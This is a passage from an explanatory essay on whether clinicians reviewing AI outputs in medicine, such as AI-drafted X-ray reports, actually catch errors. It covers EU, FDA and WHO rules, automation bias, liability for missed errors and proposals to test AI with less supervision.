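*The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that Article 26 requires hospitals themselves to appoint qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system and to give those staff the authority and technical means to intervene. Again, the duty does not cover how many errors the staff catch.

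None of this applies to medical AI yet. The rules for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products, so software that reads X-rays will generally have until August 2028. Meanwhile, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the EU's medical device law has no specific requirement for human oversight.

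### The FDA's test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, the FDA doesn't regulate clinical decision software as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. One is that it must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Software that analyses medical images always fails one of them, so a program that drafts X-ray reports from the image remains a device even if its drafts are easy to check. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, if only one suggestion is clinically appropriate. The radiologist has then already read the image and only has to check the summary and diagnosis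 the software produced from her findings.

For software to pass the independent review test, the FDA recommends that its makers explain in plain language what it is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. Software for urgent decisions can't pass, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

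The test rests on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can tell whether it is sound. The experiments give reason to doubt this. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. Yet the guidance, which is not binding, does not require developers to measure whether clinicians can make this judgment. The closest it comes is to state that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases.

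This matters more in the US than in the EU, because software that meets all four criteria avoids FDA device review. The clinician may then be checking answers from a program whose accuracy no regulator has examined.

The FDA also now more explicitly allows such software to show a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. This won't necessarily make review harder, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed a wrong first choice more often when it headed a ranked list.

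### WHO's guidance and the missing measurement

In 2024, WHO published guidance on large multi-modal models, AI models that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its recommendations to governments have no legal force. One of its principles is that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, which presumes that clinicians can recognise a wrong answer and overrule it.

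The same guidance gives reasons to doubt this. WHO warns that automation bias may lead clinicians to overlook errors they should have spotted, and that clinicians who lose skills may no longer be able to challenge an algorithm with confidence. It recommends training in how to avoid automation bias, and it calls for independent audits of models after their large-scale release. Such audits could reveal harm to patients, but WHO doesn't ask the auditors to count how many of the AI's errors clinicians catch.

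*From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes testing how people respond to incorrect AI advice, which all three texts leave out. A regulator could ask the maker to do this once, before approval, instead of leaving it to each hospital. Suppose 50 clinicians each reviewed 10 wrong answers among many right ones. If the average catch rate were around 40%, those 500 decisions would measure it to within about 4 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Decisions on the right answers would show the false override rate. The result would describe the average clinician under test conditions, so a hospital with longer queues or less experienced staff could still do worse.

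### The clinician as final check

The usual argument for having a clinician approve every AI answer is that she knows the patient and can be held accountable for the decision. Raj Rattan, an adviser at Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, describes this argument in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025). In this view, humans contribute professional judgement, context and accountability, and some of their duties, such as obtaining a patient's consent, can't be delegated to an algorithm.

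Context can change the right decision even when the AI's answer is accurate. Suppose two patients each have a nodule with a 10% chance of being cancer. One wants a biopsy immediately, and the other is 88, has severe heart failure and would refuse treatment whatever the result. A doctor has to talk to each of them to decide what to do, because even a better estimate of the risk would not be enough.

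Patients may also want a doctor involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability. *Cautious optimism* (2025) reports interviews in which one member of the public wanted a human always in the loop in healthcare "to ensure accountability and contextual understanding", while another thought that some decisions could do without human oversight. These individual opinions don't show how common either view is.

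This argument can hold even if clinicians miss most errors. If an AI's errors are missed cancers and the clinician's are unnecessary scans, her review can be worthwhile even if she catches few of the AI's mistakes. A person can also take responsibility for a decision, explain it and put it right if it goes wrong, even if they couldn't have foreseen the mistake.

However, neither knowing a patient nor being accountable for the report helps a radiologist find a nodule behind a rib, and many radiologists never meet the patients whose images they read. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) notes that a required signature records that a review took place but doesn't show that the review was effective.

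Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, therefore thinks hospitals should decide what they want the clinician to do. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes between explaining results kindly to patients and checking that the results are accurate. A doctor could do the first job very well and the second badly. If a hospital keeps her in the loop to explain results, it shouldn't count her as protection against the AI's errors.

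### Can anyone secure vigilance?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. They also point out that regulation differs greatly between kinds of medical AI. Regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device, but hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and primary care doctors often use general-purpose chatbots. Both are often unregulated, in which case the clinician's review may be the only check.

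In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and describe human oversight of medical AI "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give workload as one reason. Another is that AI can spread existing inequalities widely, and a single reviewer is badly placed to see harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose an AI is wrong for 10% of patients in general but 20% of those in a group that makes up 2% of the population. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients a year would see about 20 from that group, and the AI would be wrong for about 4 of them, rather than the 2 expected at the general rate. Even if she caught every error, she couldn't tell whether the extra 2 were due to chance. Greater vigilance would help individual patients, but someone would need to pool results from many doctors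 to discover the pattern.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts a similar example from Price, in which an algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of working that out. Doctors also can't easily look up whether a system suits their patients, since fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

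Other critics want to improve vigilance instead of relying on it less. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) consider human vigilance unreliable and suggest system designs that would make it more effective. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen want hospitals to guarantee that reviewers have knowledge, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. As Duke Health explains, hospitals should build in these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

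One advantage of these conditions is that a hospital can check them. It can find out whether a radiologist has four minutes for each draft or only one, and whether anyone has ever acted on her complaints. But she could have all four conditions and still miss the nodule, because knowing how a system works doesn't mean knowing which of its answers are wrong. If she and the AI tend to miss the same nodules, extra time may not help much either. A trial could test whether the conditions help by giving some reviewers all four and others their usual working day, then counting the AI errors each group caught.

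The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Review worked very well for dictated notes, where doctors remembered what they had said, and badly for mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Whether clinicians can be vigilant probably depends on the task, so a hospital would have to assess it separately for each use of AI.

The participants in this dispute rely on different kinds of evidence. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue mainly from workload and responsibility. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies of automation bias but base much of their argument on political and social theory. Price combines law with research showing that clinicians often fail to identify flawed models, which is direct evidence about catching errors. Van de Sande and colleagues base their argument on what an organisation has to provide.

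None of these arguments depends on whether clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy. That is reasonable, since even a perfectly calibrated doctor can lack the time to check a draft. Rattan does cite the diagnostic errors and cognitive biases of unaided doctors as reasons to doubt the human safeguard, but these don't show that doctors would miss the AI's mistakes.

### Who answers for a missed error

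If a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report that omits a tumour, the patient might have a claim against her, the hospital or the software's maker. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026), courts might expect the physician, as the final decision-maker, to have verified the output. The hospital may be at fault if it used an untested tool or trained its staff badly, and the developer may be at fault if the system was flawed. The article calls for guidance on how to divide responsibility fairly among them.

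Liability can also affect how well people review. In the thyroid example that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe, the doctor who overrides the AI risks being liable for a late diagnosis. Suppose that when a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor is right 60% of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Her patients are better off if she overrides it. But suppose also that 10% of her wrong overrides lead to a legal claim, compared with 2% of the AI errors she accepts, because she can say she followed the software. Overriding then carries a 4% risk of a claim (0.4 × 10%) and accepting a 1.2% risk (0.6 × 2%). She is legally safer if she accepts the worse answer. (These numbers are invented, and in a place where courts blamed doctors more for following bad advice, the incentive would run the other way.)

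Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. This is practical because a hospital can hire more staff and a developer can fix the software, while a clinician can only try harder. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) similarly describes how someone can be responsible for checking a document without having the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly.

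The main counterargument is that a clinician with nothing at stake might check less carefully. A compromise would hold her liable for careless review and the organisations liable for errors that a careful reviewer would also have missed. But to apply it, a court would need to know how often careful reviewers miss errors of that kind, and regulators don't require anyone to measure this.

WHO suggests that governments consider strict liability, under which developers, providers and deployers would have to compensate patients for harm from an AI error even if nobody had been careless. WHO acknowledges that this might discourage the use of more advanced AI, but thinks it might also discourage unnecessary risks. Another option is a no-fault fund, like those that compensate people for vaccine injuries.

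Under either arrangement, the patient would not have to prove that the radiologist should have seen the tumour, but someone would still have to discover the error. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price writes that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that a health system that notices a problem has no obvious way to share the information widely. Patients may not know that their doctor used AI. The review of AI in nursing found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

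### Whether AI is ready to act alone

Price wants regulators to prepare for medical AI that works without constant review. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that healthcare providers are poorly prepared for the burden governance places on them. For now, he would give them clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how well AI performs with minimal oversight, and experts to check random samples of its work once it is in use.

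Price's case is strongest where there are few specialists. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer, it adds little in a town that has none. Kabata and Thaldar, in *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings*, describe the same conflict between rules that require a human and the hope that AI can fill gaps in expertise in remote areas. Abulibdeh and colleagues agree that many poorer countries can't realistically have a human always available, but they would give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, while Price would focus on proving that the systems can be trusted with less supervision.

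The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) is more cautious. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* would keep accountable humans in the loop and regulate fully autonomous systems most closely. AMIA agrees with the critics that having a clinician check the output is not enough, and also wants humans involved in designing, approving and monitoring AI.

AMIA also notes that people generally regard AI as lower risk when a clinician stands between it and the patient. If regulators act on that view, they may scrutinise a system less because a clinician reviews its answers, even though the review achieves little. With the catch rate of 24% and false override rate of 2% from the earlier example, review would raise the share of wrong answers from 5% to 5.7%. Price's proposal avoids this problem because testing the AI without a reviewer measures its error rate before anyone assumes that a human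 will catch the errors.

Whether AI could pass such a test depends on the task. BMJ Digital Health & AI says that studies in which AI alone beats doctors who use it don't reflect the full range or depth of clinical practice, and calls for studies of patients in live settings. The largest trial of AI in breast screening had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what would happen without one. Rattan considers current systems too fragile to use without clinicians, but expects that as AI improves, human reviewers may add errors to a reliable system. The net-benefit condition supports this expectation, because it becomes harder for reviewers to meet as the AI improves.

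Random checks would still need experts, but far fewer. To show that an AI makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, someone would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no such error. A remote clinic couldn't do that alone, but specialists elsewhere could check answers pooled from many clinics. They would have to work out the right answers without relying on the AI's.
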